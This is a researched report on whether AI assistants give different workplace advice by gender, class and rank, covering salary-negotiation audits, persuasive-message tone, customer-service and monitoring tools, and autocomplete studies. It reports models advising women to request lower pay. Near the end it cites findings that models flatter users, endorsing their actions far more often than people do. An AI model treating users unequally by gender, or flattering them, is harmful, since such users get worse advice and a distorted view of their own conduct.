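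Advice that ranks shares and relocation money low could cost women money, because the pay gap among MIT graduates came entirely from such extras. The advice also disadvantages men who want time with their children, because parental leave is easier to get if somebody suggests asking for it.

Born and colleagues then tested whether the pattern followed a stereotype. They had 500 American adults rate how strongly they associated each of the 25 terms with a traditional breadwinner (−10) or a traditional caregiver (+10). They compared these ratings with how much more importance the models gave each term for men than for women. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two lists have the same order and −1 if one is the reverse of the other, was −0.71. The more strongly people associated a term with caregiving, the less the models tended to favor it for men relative to women.

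With only 25 terms, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.86 to −0.45. Even a correlation of −0.45 would be hard to attribute to chance, and the relationship appeared in all four models.

Born and colleagues argue that applying a group average to someone who has said nothing about her own wishes is discrimination, even if the average is right. Their argument would cover a model that mentions flexible hours first to a woman because women on average care more about them, although this could be defended as a reasonable guess if the model has no other information about her. They add that the averages aren't fixed, citing research in which women and men differed less in their stated preference for family-friendly terms once they could see how much later pay those terms would cost them.

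The second answer is stronger here. A woman can choose part-time work knowing what she would give up, but if she asks for it because it was high on a list, she may never have considered the alternative. The audit did not compare the models' rankings with what women and men in these jobs want, so it can't show whether the models exaggerate a real difference or reproduce it accurately.

It also does not show whether anyone acts on the advice. Earlier research has found that people's expectations before a negotiation affect what they get, which makes an effect plausible, but no one in either study negotiated anything. The questions were in English and concerned American jobs. An audit of finished models also cannot show whether the pattern comes from the original training text or from later training on human ratings. All four models are smaller or older than the strongest ones of December 2026.

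The second study used only names that Americans tend to associate with White people, because race might also change the advice. That caution seems justified, since *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) had models estimate salaries for matched résumés and found that differences between races varied much more from model to model than the gap between women and men did. In one version of the test, 19 of 30 comparisons between races were significant for GPT-3.5, five for Mistral and none for Llama. The $5,820 figure is therefore weak evidence of what advice a Black or Hispanic woman would get.

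### Two earlier audits of salary advice

In June 2024, *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* (Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2024) had found a much smaller gap. The researchers sent 395,200 requests to four versions of ChatGPT. In half, a recent graduate about to join Google as a program manager asked what salary to request, and in the other half, the hiring manager asked what to offer. The researchers varied the graduate's pronouns, university and degree subject.

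When graduates stated their own pronouns, all four versions recommended a higher salary for "he/him" than for "she/her", by about $1,000 on average, or 1%. When the hiring manager asked and wrote "he" or "she", no version showed a significant difference. The models tended to give round numbers, which could make the gap look bigger than it was. GPT-4o tended to answer in steps of $5,000, so its median was $140,000 for men and $135,000 for women, even though its averages differed by only $809.

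Other details changed the recommendations far more than gender did. On average, the models recommended about $12,600 less for a history graduate than for one who mentioned no subject, and about $7,100 more for a Harvard graduate than for one who mentioned no university. They recommended about $1,400 more for graduates of Hogwarts, the school in the Harry Potter books. Switching from the oldest version of ChatGPT to the newest raised the recommendation to graduates by more than $20,000, so for an individual user in 2024, the choice of model had a much larger effect than gender.

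The two audits differ too much to show that models became more biased between 2024 and 2026. Geiger and colleagues asked about a beginner at a single, much-discussed employer, for which a model may have seen many reports of actual salaries. Born and colleagues asked about experienced managers and consultants, whose pay varies more. The audits also used different models and prompts. Both found that the choice of model changes the advice considerably.

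*Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues, 2025) tested salary advice for jobs in Denver in five fields, including law, medicine and engineering. The user said, for example, "I am a female" and asked what salary to request for a junior or senior post. Four models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, answered each version of the prompt 30 times. The researchers report cases in which the models advised women to request substantially lower salaries than men, and 27.8% of all comparisons were statistically significant.

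Only one in ten of the comparisons behind that percentage was between a woman and a man, so it doesn't measure gender bias. The researchers also compared four ethnic groups with one another, and expatriates with migrants and refugees. In their most dramatic result, a "male Asian expatriate" got significantly higher figures than a "female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 tests. But the researchers had built those two characters from the groups with the highest and lowest average recommendations, so a large gap was likely. A model may also assume that a refugee has less local work experience than an expatriate.

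The Next Web (2025), in its account of this research, describes OpenAI's o3 advising a woman to ask for $280,000. This example is widely repeated, but o3 is not one of the models in the paper.

Sorokovikova and colleagues found that the same label can matter in one task and hardly at all in another. When they prompted models to answer exam questions as a woman, a man or a member of another group, only two of 720 comparisons remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. When users of a stated sex asked whether their own answers were right, some models marked women's answers correct more often than men's, even when the answers were wrong. The differences were clearest in salary advice. A salary request leaves more room for assumptions about the person because, unlike an exam question, it has no correct answer that holds regardless of who is asking.

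### Warmer words to women, blunter ones to men

Gender can also affect the wording of a text. In an early test, *Gender Bias in LLM-generated Interview Responses*, Kong, Lee and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude write answers to five common interview questions for applicants to 60 jobs, using popular American names and matching pronouns. They then counted different kinds of words in the answers.

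The interview answers that the models wrote for men were longer and contained more language about achievement and risk, while those for women contained more emotional language and more references to other people. A woman who rehearsed such an answer would practise a less assertive account of herself than a man who used the same prompt. However, the models are now very old, and we can't tell from word counts which answer an interviewer would prefer.

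Later work studied the reader's gender instead of the writer's. In *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models pairs of requests, such as "Write a persuasive message asking my female coworker to swap lunch shifts with me" and the same request with "male". They used 150 requests for personal messages and 150 for political arguments aimed at women or men. The models included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, DeepSeek R1 and several versions of Llama and Qwen.

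GPT-4o compared the two texts in each pair on 19 qualities, such as politeness, directness and appeals to emotion. For each quality it gave a score from −3 to 3, depending on which text had more of it. The researchers ran every comparison twice, with the texts in the opposite order the second time, in case GPT-4o favored whichever came first. They then averaged the scores for each quality and added up the averages, ignoring plus and minus signs:

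> G = Σ |Dⱼ|

Here Dⱼ is the average difference for quality j, and G is the total gap between texts for women and texts for men. A model that wrote the same way to women and men would score close to 0.

All 13 models showed the same general pattern. Their messages to women were more affectionate, polite, emotional and focused on the relationship, while those to men were more direct and agentic and relied more on practical reasons. For example, Llama 3.3 drafted messages inviting a sibling to learn a language. The brother's version calls it "a game-changer for our careers", while the sister's mentions looking forward to "quality time together". The total gender gap was significantly larger in GPT-5's messages than in those of the older GPT-4.1, so newer models weren't necessarily more even-handed.

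The finding doesn't seem to come from GPT-4o's own stereotypes. When the researchers replaced words such as "man" and "woman" in the texts with neutral ones, its scores hardly changed. Human readers of Llama's texts also picked the versions written for women as warmer and those written for men as more direct. The pattern largely held when GPT-5 mini wrote in 15 languages besides English. But the requests stayed in English, so this test doesn't show what someone who types in Korean would get. Won and Hu found that the language of the question can change the advice.

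At work, the difference could affect how clearly people learn what a colleague wants. In an invented example, a manager asks an assistant for two messages about a missed deadline, one to a man and one to a woman. The man's message reads, "I need the figures by noon so that we can still send the report today." The woman's reads, "I know how much you've had on, and it would mean a lot to the team if you could get the figures over." If the pattern holds for criticism as it does for persuasion, the woman would get a kinder but less useful message, without the noon deadline or the reason for it.

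How often this happens in practice is uncertain. People usually write "Maria" or "my colleague" to a chatbot, so the unusual phrase "my female coworker" may signal that gender is relevant. Pauli and colleagues didn't test which messages persuade people better, and their requests covered friends and family as well as work.

*Illusion of Equality* (2026), a study by the communications firm LLYC, suggests that assistants also speak differently to users depending on gender. LLYC reports that five models spoke to young women like a friend and to young men like a coach, with more direct commands. The firm presents its results as a campaign against bias, and some of them are weaker than the labels "friend" and "coach" suggest. For example, the models appealed to friendship in about a third of their answers to young women, but at most 13% more often than with young men.

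### Why a name mattered in one test and not in another

These results seem to conflict with the experiment on hedged requests, in which Van Koevering and Field found that adding a man's or a woman's name made no significant difference to GPT-4's drafts. The audits conveyed gender in quite different ways:

| Audit | How the model learned the gender | What it produced | Effect of gender |
|---|---|---|---|
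| Geiger and colleagues, graduate asking | "My pronouns are she/her" | Salary to request | About $1,000 more for men |
| Geiger and colleagues, employer asking | "She has a bachelor's degree" | Salary to offer | No significant difference between "he" and "she" |
| Born and colleagues, first study | The candidate stated it | Open negotiation advice | $2,408 more for men, different terms |
| Born and colleagues, second study | First name and pronouns | Target salary and a ranking | $1,594 to $15,915 more for men, different ranking |
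| Van Koevering and Field | "Sign off as" and a name | Emails and job letters | No significant effect on style or complexity |
| Pauli and colleagues | "My female coworker" | Persuasive messages | Warmer to women, more direct to men |

Researchers disagree about which gender cues are explicit. Van Koevering and Field call a name explicit because they contrast it with a way of writing, while Born and colleagues call it implicit because they contrast it with a plain statement of gender. Born and colleagues' second study also included pronouns among the implicit cues, though "she" leaves little for a model to infer. The results in the table don't show a simple rule about which kind of cue matters more. Geiger and colleagues found that stating the gender had a larger effect than using a pronoun, while Born and colleagues found a larger gap with names and pronouns, but the two studies used different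 models and questions.

How the prompts used the name is a better explanation. In the negotiation audit, the model had to estimate the worth of the person named. The name was only a sign-off in the other experiment, and a model can write "Best regards, Jennifer" under an email about a mid-year review without evaluating Jennifer.

The researchers also measured different things. Van Koevering and Field looked at features such as word length, readability and formality, which depend mostly on the kind of document. A name could have changed what an email asked for, such as a two-day extension instead of four days, without affecting any of these features. Their result therefore shows that a signature had little effect on GPT-4's style, but not that names are harmless in drafts.

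Sample size explains part of the contrast. An 80% chance of detecting the smallest of the four salary gaps, 0.14 standard deviations, requires about 800 answers for each gender. Born and colleagues had around 10,000 for each gender from every model. The experiment with signatures used 2,068 requests across three kinds of document, so it could easily have missed an effect that small. It would probably have detected an effect the size of the largest salary gap, 0.56 standard deviations, which requires only about 50 answers for each gender. The models also differed, since most of those in the negotiation audit are much newer than GPT-4.

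A direct test must hold the task and the model constant and change only the demographic cue. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) describes such a comparison, using first names, dialect, earlier conversations and plain labels such as "Black male". As the title indicates, the choice of cue can change the conclusion. An audit that finds no gender bias when it uses names is therefore weak evidence that the same model's responses won't vary with gender when the cue is different.

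Differences in advice by gender matter more as assistants remember their users. Sorokovikova and colleagues point out that people rarely state their sex and origin when they ask about pay, but an assistant with a memory may already have both from earlier chats. A woman who doesn't give her name may still get the advice meant for a woman because she asked the same assistant about maternity leave last month.

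## Social class and rank

The imaginary users in the salary audits are nearly all professionals, who can usually expect an employer to listen when they ask for something. Many other workers have bosses who expect them to follow instructions pleasantly, and advice that suits a consultant could get them into trouble.

Sociologists usually define *class* by education and occupation, either a person's own or their parents'. *Rank* is a person's position in a particular workplace. The two often go together, but a supermarket manager who left school at 16 outranks a law student who stacks shelves there in the summer.

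### Children who ask and children who don't

For *Unequal Childhoods* (2003), the sociologist Annette Lareau and her assistants followed 12 American families with children of about nine or ten, visiting each family roughly 20 times in a month. In one scene, a middle-class mother driving her son to a check-up tells him to think of questions for the doctor, and he asks one at the appointment. Lareau concluded that middle-class children were developing a sense of *entitlement*, a belief that they may question professionals and ask institutions to adjust to them, while working-class children were developing a sense of *constraint* and tended to defer to people in authority.

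Lareau watched the children with their parents, so she couldn't show how they behaved without them. For *Coached for the Classroom*, Calarco (2014) visited classrooms in a public elementary school near a large city on the US East Coast at least twice a week for three school years. According to Zubrzycki (2011), in *School & District Management Report Roundup*, she observed 56 white students and, in the last six months, counted how often they asked for attention. Middle-class children asked for help more often and more assertively, and Penn Today reports that they got more help as a result.

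Calarco also asked parents what children should do in imaginary situations. In one, a boy doesn't understand a question on a science test. Every middle-class parent said he should go to the teacher, while the working-class parents said he should work hard and try his best. In *Help-Seekers and Silent Strugglers*, Calarco quotes a middle-class mother who tells her children, "The answer's always no until you ask." A working-class father had told his daughter not to ask about a confusing comment on her report card, because the teacher "probably wouldn't be too happy".

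The father was drawing on his memory of a teacher who yelled at his class for not understanding a test. But Calarco never saw a teacher at this school punish a student for seeking help, so students who asked usually benefited. At a model rocket launch, for example, the parachute strings on two children's rockets broke. A middle-class boy got a new string from a teacher and launched his rocket four times, while a working-class girl repaired hers alone and launched it twice.

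The teachers often complained that middle-class students were reluctant to tackle hard problems, and praised working-class students for their work ethic. Yet they unintentionally rewarded the middle-class students' style. Managers may do the same if they value employees who never complain but give raises to those who ask. Calarco didn't follow the children into jobs, but one middle-class mother pointed out that parents don't call the boss to explain that their daughter doesn't understand the work, and that an employee who can't ask for help may get fired.

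The working-class parents' advice reflects more than a lack of confidence. Metzgar (2018), discussing Calarco's later book in *Middle-Class Influence vs. Working-Class Character*, emphasises that these parents cared more about their children's long-term character, while middle-class parents put academic success first. An assistant that tells everyone to "advocate for yourself" is therefore giving practical advice and also taking sides in a disagreement about how to behave.

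Class is also an unreliable guide to how any particular person grew up. *Social Class Differences in Parenting* (Golann, Kozlowski and Brennan, 2026) analysed videos of mealtimes in 12 families with children under six and found that half of the families mixed the styles that earlier research had called middle-class and working-class. A study of 12 families at mealtimes can't overturn Calarco's findings about classrooms, but it is a reason not to guess someone's manners from their parents' jobs. Golann and colleagues also note that deference can help working-class people when they need services from officials, and that middle-class Black parents discourage their children from acting entitled with the police.

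### Polish

The psychologist Nicole Stephens and her colleagues describe a similar difference between *independent* and *interdependent* norms. Under independent norms, a good student or employee expresses opinions, makes choices and tries to influence others, while under interdependent norms, a good one pays attention to other people's needs and fits in with the group. Interdependent norms can be compatible with the self-reliance that Calarco's working-class families valued, since a child who doesn't want to bother the teacher is both working alone and adjusting to what the child thinks the teacher wants.

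In *Unseen Disadvantage* (2012), Stephens and colleagues surveyed administrators at leading American universities, most of whom described their institution's culture as more independent than interdependent. In experiments, new students read a welcome letter that emphasised either following one's own path or being part of a community, and then worked on short puzzles. Students whose parents had no four-year degree did worse than other students after reading the independent letter, but the gap disappeared after the interdependent one. Solving puzzles at a university is very different from having a performance review, but the result suggests that being told to "make your voice heard" doesn't encourage everyone equally.

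Elite employers often look for a particularly refined form of independent norms. For *Hiring as Cultural Matching* (2012), the sociologist Lauren Rivera interviewed 120 people who hired for top American law firms, investment banks and consultancies, and spent nine months observing recruitment at one firm. More than half of those interviewed ranked cultural fit as the most important criterion at the interview stage. Her book *Pedigree* (2015) describes how interviewers also judged *polish*, which meant seeming relaxed but not casual, showing excitement without gushing, and leading the conversation without dominating it.

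People who grew up among professionals have had years to practise this. In a later experiment by Rivera and András Tilcsik (2016), employers never met the candidates, so firms couldn't defend their choices by saying that polish is part of the job because clients expect it. The researchers sent 316 applications from invented law students to large American law firms. The students had equally good grades, but some résumés suggested a wealthy background, with interests such as sailing and polo, while others suggested a modest one, with details such as track and field and an award for students on financial aid.

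In a study of hiring in law, about 16% of applications from wealthy-seeming men led to an interview invitation, compared with about 1% for men who seemed to come from modest backgrounds. For women, the figures were about 4% and 6%. Lawyers the researchers interviewed afterwards doubted that wealthy-seeming women would stay committed to the job. Coaching someone to sound upper-class may therefore help a man much more than a woman, at least in law.

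In *The Class Ceiling* (2019), the sociologists Sam Friedman and Daniel Laurison used a large British employment survey to study people in professional and managerial jobs. Those from working-class families earned about 16% less than those whose parents had held such jobs. Part of the gap came from factors such as working outside London or for smaller companies. To look for other causes, Friedman and Laurison interviewed actors and people at an accountancy firm, a television broadcaster and an architecture practice.

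Success at the accountancy firm depended partly on polish, while people at the broadcaster valued a studied informality, with casual clothes and joking that outsiders found hard to get right. The formal tone that assistants tend to produce could therefore help a trainee accountant but make a trainee producer look stiff. Assistants also change informal writing more than formal writing, so people whose style is furthest from the professional one are likely to lose more of it than others do.

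### Paid to be pleasant

Employers in service jobs usually want their staff to display particular emotions. For *The Managed Heart* (1983), the sociologist Arlie Russell Hochschild observed flight attendant training at Delta Air Lines and interviewed attendants and bill collectors. According to the publisher's description of the book, the airline needed its attendants to be "nicer than natural", while the collectors had to be "nastier than natural". Trainers asked attendants to think of the cabin as their living room and the passengers as guests, so that they would feel some of the warmth they had to show.

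According to the publisher's description, an estimated third or so of American men and half of American women had jobs that required substantial emotional labor. Those jobs weren't all low-paid, and Hochschild's *Between the Toe and the Heel* discusses how emotional labor is spread across the social classes. A lawyer has to stay calm with a frightened client but usually has some freedom to decide how, while an attendant works under a company's instructions and supervision.

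A consultant and a receptionist who ask an assistant how to handle rude visitors "professionally" need different answers. Suppose a visitor arrives half an hour late and is rude about the parking. The consultant can say, "We have 30 minutes left, so let's start with the budget," and seem professional for protecting the schedule. To seem professional, the receptionist who greeted the same visitor is expected to hide any annoyance, smile and say, "No problem at all, can I get you a coffee?" The wrong answer could get the receptionist reprimanded or make the consultant look weak.

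Having to speak up can constrain professionals, just as having to defer constrains service workers. Some quiet engineers would love a job that never required them to challenge anyone in a meeting. But professionals are expected to speak up in pursuit of their own interests, while service workers are expected to put a customer's feelings first for the employer's benefit.

### An assistant in the customer chat

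In customer service, the employer can also choose the assistant's style. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied one of the first large companies to use a language model in customer service, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021. The company sold business software, and its support agents, most of them in the Philippines, answered typed questions from small-business owners in the United States.

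A tool based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, processed each chat and suggested replies that the agent could use, edit or ignore. Its developer had trained it on past chats, giving more weight to those of the best agents, and trained it further to favour replies that expressed empathy and avoided unprofessional language. Typical suggestions included "Happy to help you get this fixed asap". On average, agents followed 38% of the suggestions, and those who were sceptical at first followed more over time.

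The researchers had data on 5,172 agents and about three million chats. The company introduced the tool gradually, so the researchers could compare agents before and after they got access, and with colleagues who didn't have it yet. Agents with the tool resolved 15% more problems per hour. The least skilled improved most, while the most skilled got slightly faster in some ways but slightly worse in quality.

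The tool also changed how agents wrote. After an agent got access, their messages became less like their own earlier ones, and the change was larger for less skilled agents. The messages of high- and low-skilled agents also became more alike, with similarity rising from 0.55 to 0.61 on a scale where 1 means two texts have the same meaning. For comparison, the similarity between an agent's messages in different months before the tool arrived was 0.67. The increase was modest, and changes in what customers asked about may have contributed to it.

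The agents' English also became more American. Google's Gemini model scored their messages on how easy they were to understand and on whether a native speaker of American English might have written them. Both scores rose, especially for agents in the Philippines. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note, for example, that Filipino agents often wish customers "a blessed day", which is correct English but unusual in the United States. A score that rises when agents drop such phrases measures conformity to the customers' norms as well as clarity. It may be reasonable for this company to want that conformity, but only the agents had to adapt.

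The agents did benefit. On a scale from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), the average tone of customers' messages improved by 0.18, or half a standard deviation. Customers often swore at agents or typed at them in capitals, so this improved their working conditions. The share of chats in which customers asked to speak to a manager, previously about 6%, fell by almost a quarter. Newer agents also seemed less likely to leave, though the evidence for that is weaker. Customers' ratings in satisfaction surveys didn't change.

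Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the more empathetic replies may have improved customers' moods. But the tone of the agents' messages, as measured, hardly changed, because it was already very positive. Customers may instead have been happier because chats were about four minutes shorter, or because they treated agents who sounded American with more respect. The study can't separate these explanations, and the last would make the result less welcome.

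When technical faults shut the tool off, agents who had followed its suggestions closely still finished chats faster than they had before using it, so they had evidently learned something. But the researchers measured only the length of chats during these outages, so the agents may have learned to ask better questions about software rather than to write in a warmer or more American style.

Some service workers welcome such tools. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a survey of customer-service agents at the Chinese company Alibaba in which 77% agreed that the AI's suggestions made them faster and about 67% agreed that the suggestions improved their service. Agents with many angry customers waiting may be glad not to have to compose every polite reply themselves.

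### Counting "please" and "thank you"

A system that monitors politeness may leave workers less choice than suggested replies do. In February 2026, Burger King was testing headsets with a voice assistant called Patty, which uses OpenAI's technology, in 500 US restaurants. Patty answers recipe questions and warns managers when supplies run low. *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets* (Durbin, 2026) reports that Patty can also track when employees say words such as "welcome", "please" and "thank you", and share that with managers.

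heise online's *Burger King* describes the purpose as producing friendliness scores. The company told Durbin that the system was a coaching tool and that it was "not about scoring individuals or enforcing scripts". Both accounts could be accurate if the scores are for a whole restaurant. But if only one person is taking drive-through orders on a Tuesday afternoon, a manager can easily work out whose score it is.

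A count of polite words is also a poor measure of friendliness. An employee can say "thank you" with contempt, and another can joke with a regular customer without using any of the key words. By this measure the second employee would be less friendly, although the customer might well disagree. Burger King says the words are only one of many signals, which would reduce the problem if managers look at the others too.

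Just Not Sorry discouraged office workers from writing "just" and "sorry", while Patty checks whether people serving burgers say "please" and "thank you". Together, these lists show how differently employers and coaches treat courtesy in high-paid and low-paid jobs, although the lists don't exactly contradict each other.

### What models tell people with less power

Rank can also matter within a single office. Cloverleaf's *The Relational Risk Inside Your AI Rollout* (September 2026) tested how five leading AI models advise employees in conflict. Cloverleaf sells AI coaching for workplace relationships, so it benefits from findings that make general-purpose assistants look bad at giving such advice.

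Its researchers wrote five conflicts and ran each one three times through every model, for 75 conversations in all. In each conversation, the user began calmly and then sent two increasingly frustrated messages. Three trained reviewers scored the final answer from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including whether it helped the user understand the other person, whether it named the user's own part in the problem, and whether it encouraged repairing the relationship. The average totals, out of 25, were:

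| Conflict | The user's position | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A new manager struggles with former peers | Has authority over them | 16.5 |
| A new peer steamrolls the user's team | Equal | 13.8 |
| A senior leader keeps rejecting the user's ideas | Far below | 13.0 |
| A colleague gets the credit before a promotion | Below a boss who favors the colleague | 10.5 |
| A boss micromanages | Directly below | 10.2 |

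An answer that was neutral on every quality would score 15. Only the new manager got advice that was, on average, better than neutral by this standard. One model's answer to that manager included the line, "You are executing, but you are not yet leading." Users with less power got much more agreement, such as "You are living in reality, and you're being punished for it." In the two conflicts with an unfair or controlling boss, 27 of 30 answers mentioned leaving as an option, including at least one from each model.

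These answers are far more heated than the calm emails models write for HR officers. An assistant may passionately take a user's side in private and still draft a restrained message to the boss. Models' tendency to affirm users probably explains some of the agreement, but it can't by itself explain why they challenged the new manager.

The scoring treats repairing the relationship as the right goal. An answer that said the user was right and the boss was the problem got the lowest mark, while neutral advice got a 3. Cloverleaf had designed every conflict so that the other person meant well, but the models saw only the user's angry account. Some real bosses steal credit or bully people, and their employees might be helped more by "document everything" than by advice to show vulnerability. A reviewer who cared most about protecting the weaker party could have ranked the same answers quite differently.

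Some of Cloverleaf's headline figures also sound worse than they are. Cloverleaf states in its summary that every model tells frustrated employees to leave their jobs, but the 27 answers include suggestions to update a résumé or look at other teams. It also reports that only 3 of 638 pieces of advice were about genuinely investing in the relationship. Many people would consider asking the other person what they meant a good start, but Cloverleaf's definitions excluded it because the aim might be to manage the person rather than build trust.

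The biggest problem with the finding about rank is that each level of power came with a different conflict. New managers are responsible for the people they complain about, so a good coach would probably challenge them more regardless of their power. To isolate rank, researchers would have to present the same conflict from both sides, once as told by the boss who checks every draft and once as told by the employee who writes them. There was only one conflict at each level, and the answers barely varied between runs, so the results are a good reason to do that test but can't replace it.

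### Who can afford to leave

If the models do suggest leaving more often to people with less power, whether this is good advice depends on money and alternatives, which the user may not have mentioned. A software engineer with savings and messages from recruiters can look for another job with little risk. Someone who needs Friday's pay for the rent can't afford a gap between jobs, and an employee whose visa or family health insurance depends on the employer could lose that as well as wages. In the United States, people who resign without good cause generally can't claim unemployment benefits.

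Low-paid workers also quit. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite industry estimates that 60% of contact-center agents leave every year. Many low-paid workers deal with a bad boss by leaving, partly because complaining may get them nowhere. How much leaving helps depends on what other jobs they can get. If the next call center has the same pay and the same scripts, advice to "take your talent elsewhere" is less useful than help finding out which local employers offer predictable shifts.

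An assistant can easily make advice to leave safer by telling the user not to resign before getting a written offer and by explaining what might happen to their benefits. Advice to stay and repair things is also risky, because a boss can most easily punish a worker who can't afford to leave, for example by cutting their hours after a frank conversation. It may be sensible for that worker to write down dates and incidents or talk to a union representative before raising the problem with the boss.

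### How to audit by class

There seems to be much less research on how models treat users of different classes than on gender. None of the main audits of workplace advice varied class directly. Geiger and colleagues found that models suggested higher salaries for Harvard graduates, but a university's name signals qualifications as well as background. Kou and colleagues' experiment with casual English and dialects didn't assess workplace advice. Cloverleaf varied rank, with the limits already described.

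A better audit could begin with 200 problems that occur in many jobs, such as a manager who changes agreed hours or blames the wrong person for a mistake. Researchers would give each problem to the models with the same facts but different details about the user. In one version, the user might pack boxes in a warehouse, and in another analyse sales for the same company. Other versions would change the parents' occupations, to separate the effect of the user's background from that of their current job. The user's rank and writing style would also have to vary separately, since a model might react to slang rather than to the user's job.

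The models would give advice and draft a message to the manager. Researchers could record whether the advice was to raise the problem, put up with it or leave, and whether it mentioned legal rights or a union. In the drafts, they could count apologies and softening phrases. If models suggested leaving in 50% of answers to one group and 40% to another, researchers would need about 390 answers per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Asking each of the 200 problems twice per group would be roughly enough, whereas Cloverleaf had 15 answers for each conflict.

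Different advice for the two workers could be justified. If the warehouse worker is easier to replace, a warning about losing shifts may be accurate, and identical advice could be worse. People who do these jobs should therefore judge whether the advice would work with their own managers. The clearest sign of bias would be advising the analyst to ask for the agreed hours and the warehouse worker to be flexible when both have the same contract and right to complain.

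## Whether users take on the style they are offered

An audit can show what a model recommends, but a norm spreads only if people adopt it. Users can restore a blunt sentence that the assistant softened, or ignore its advice to confront a manager. Those who accept its wording may use it for one email and go on talking as before, or may gradually start to write and speak that way without help. Most experiments have tested only whether people use the wording in the task at hand.

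### Autocomplete in India and the United States

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested autocomplete suggestions, the grey words that appear as someone types. They recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, all of whom had lived in only one country. Each participant wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favorite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. GPT-4o offered suggestions of up to ten words to 65 randomly chosen participants, and the other 53 wrote without suggestions.

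Participants accepted only about one in eight of the suggestions they saw, but on average the accepted suggestions made up 53% of each text by an Indian participant and 42% of each by an American.

The researchers used an OpenAI model to represent each text's meaning as a list of numbers, then calculated how similar the lists were. The average similarity between an Indian's text and an American's on the same topic was 0.48 when both wrote alone and 0.54 when both had suggestions, an increase of 0.44 standard deviations. To find out how much each group's writing had changed, they compared texts one group wrote with suggestions to texts the other wrote alone. Suggestions brought the Indians' writing closer to the Americans' natural style by 0.22 standard deviations, and the Americans' writing closer to the Indians' by 0.12.

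The change was clearest in the emails. A simple program trained to identify a writer's country was right for 82.9% of the emails people wrote alone, but for only 60% of those written with suggestions. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right for 55% of the second group, because 36 of its 65 writers were Indian. The program could therefore detect almost no national difference in the emails written with suggestions, although 118 emails are very few for this kind of test.

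It is less certain that the Indians were adopting an American style. Both groups took about half their words from the same model, which would make their writing harder to tell apart whatever style the model used. The Indians also accepted more of the model's text. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge this difference but treat it as part of the finding, since people who rely more on a tool will be changed more by it. That is a good reason to expect larger effects in India, but it doesn't show that the model's style is American.

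The most common suggestions for the email included "finds you well" and "request a two-week", which are standard office English in many countries. Agarwal and colleagues warn that Western suggestions could make emails too direct and informal for a boss who expects deference. But they didn't measure directness or politeness, so their experiment can't show that anyone asked for leave more bluntly.

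The other texts give some idea of which suggestions people notice. The first festival that GPT-4o suggested was always Christmas, but only five of the 36 Indians with suggestions wrote about it, compared with three of the 24 without. People who wanted to write about Diwali kept typing. With suggestions, though, their descriptions tended to mention sweets, gifts and family gatherings, and to leave out details such as worshipping the goddess Laxmi. It seems easier to reject the wrong festival than a blander description of the right one. Someone asking for leave would probably also notice an invented reason, but might not notice that the tool had shortened an explanation of a family duty.

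### Hesitant and self-assured requests for promotion

Kadoma, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Inclusion, Control, and Ownership in Workplace AI-Mediated Communication*, varied assertiveness directly. They asked 738 American adults to write an imaginary email asking a manager for a promotion. Some wrote alone, while others got suggestions from GPT-4, which the researchers had told to sound hesitant or self-assured. A typical self-assured suggestion was "My compensation should reflect this." A hesitant one was "I certainly don't want to come across as ungrateful or discontented."

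The suggestions affected how assertive the finished emails were. Three people rated every email from 1 to 10, and the scores differed significantly between all three groups, with the self-assured group highest and the hesitant group lowest. The size of the effect is unclear, because the paper doesn't give the average scores and prints the same test result for two of the three comparisons, probably by mistake. Participants also used more of the self-assured suggestions, which made up 55% of the text in their emails, compared with 45% for the hesitant ones.

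But people who got the self-assured suggestions felt less in control of what they had written. The table shows the percentage who chose one of the top two answers on a five-point scale. "Others" are non-binary people and those who described their gender in another way; together they made up about 3% of the sample.

| Answer (%) | Hesitant style, men | Hesitant style, women and others | Self-assured style, men | Self-assured style, women and others | Significant effect of style? |
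|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In control while writing | 61.1 | 61.2 | 48.0 | 49.0 | Yes |
| In control of the final message | 73.0 | 80.2 | 59.6 | 70.7 | Yes |
| The message is mine | 55.6 | 53.5 | 41.4 | 44.1 | Yes |
| The assistant was made for people like me | 65.1 | 63.0 | 68.3 | 68.6 | No |
| The assistant sounded like me | 42.8 | 45.7 | 50.0 | 51.8 | No |

The last two rows measure what Kadoma and colleagues call inclusion. They expected women and non-binary people to feel more included by the hesitant assistant, but found no such effect. If anything, slightly more of them thought the self-assured assistant sounded like them than the hesitant one. That fits the small gender gap in tentative language that Leaper and Robnett found, and is a good reason not to give women a hesitant assistant because it will supposedly feel more natural.

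People probably felt less in control partly because they used more of the assistant's text. But in a later analysis that accounted for this, the self-assured style still lowered their combined sense of control and ownership by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. People who felt the assistant was made for them kept more of that sense even when they accepted a lot of its text. This analysis wasn't planned in advance, so it needs repeating.

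So people can adopt a firmer style without feeling that it belongs to them. That might make them less likely to use it again, or the style might start to feel like their own after a few successful emails. The experiment can't show which, since each person wrote only one email, to a fictional manager.

GPT-4 and GPT-4o are now old models. Sakai and colleagues used newer ones, but the American employees in their test had little to adopt, because the drafts were already about as soft as the employees' own emails. Newer models probably fit their suggestions to the rest of an email better. That could lead people to accept more of the suggestions, but it could also make the suggestions sound more like the user already.

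### Agreement and the willingness to apologise

An assistant can also influence what a user says to a colleague by taking the user's side. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini. They reported that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

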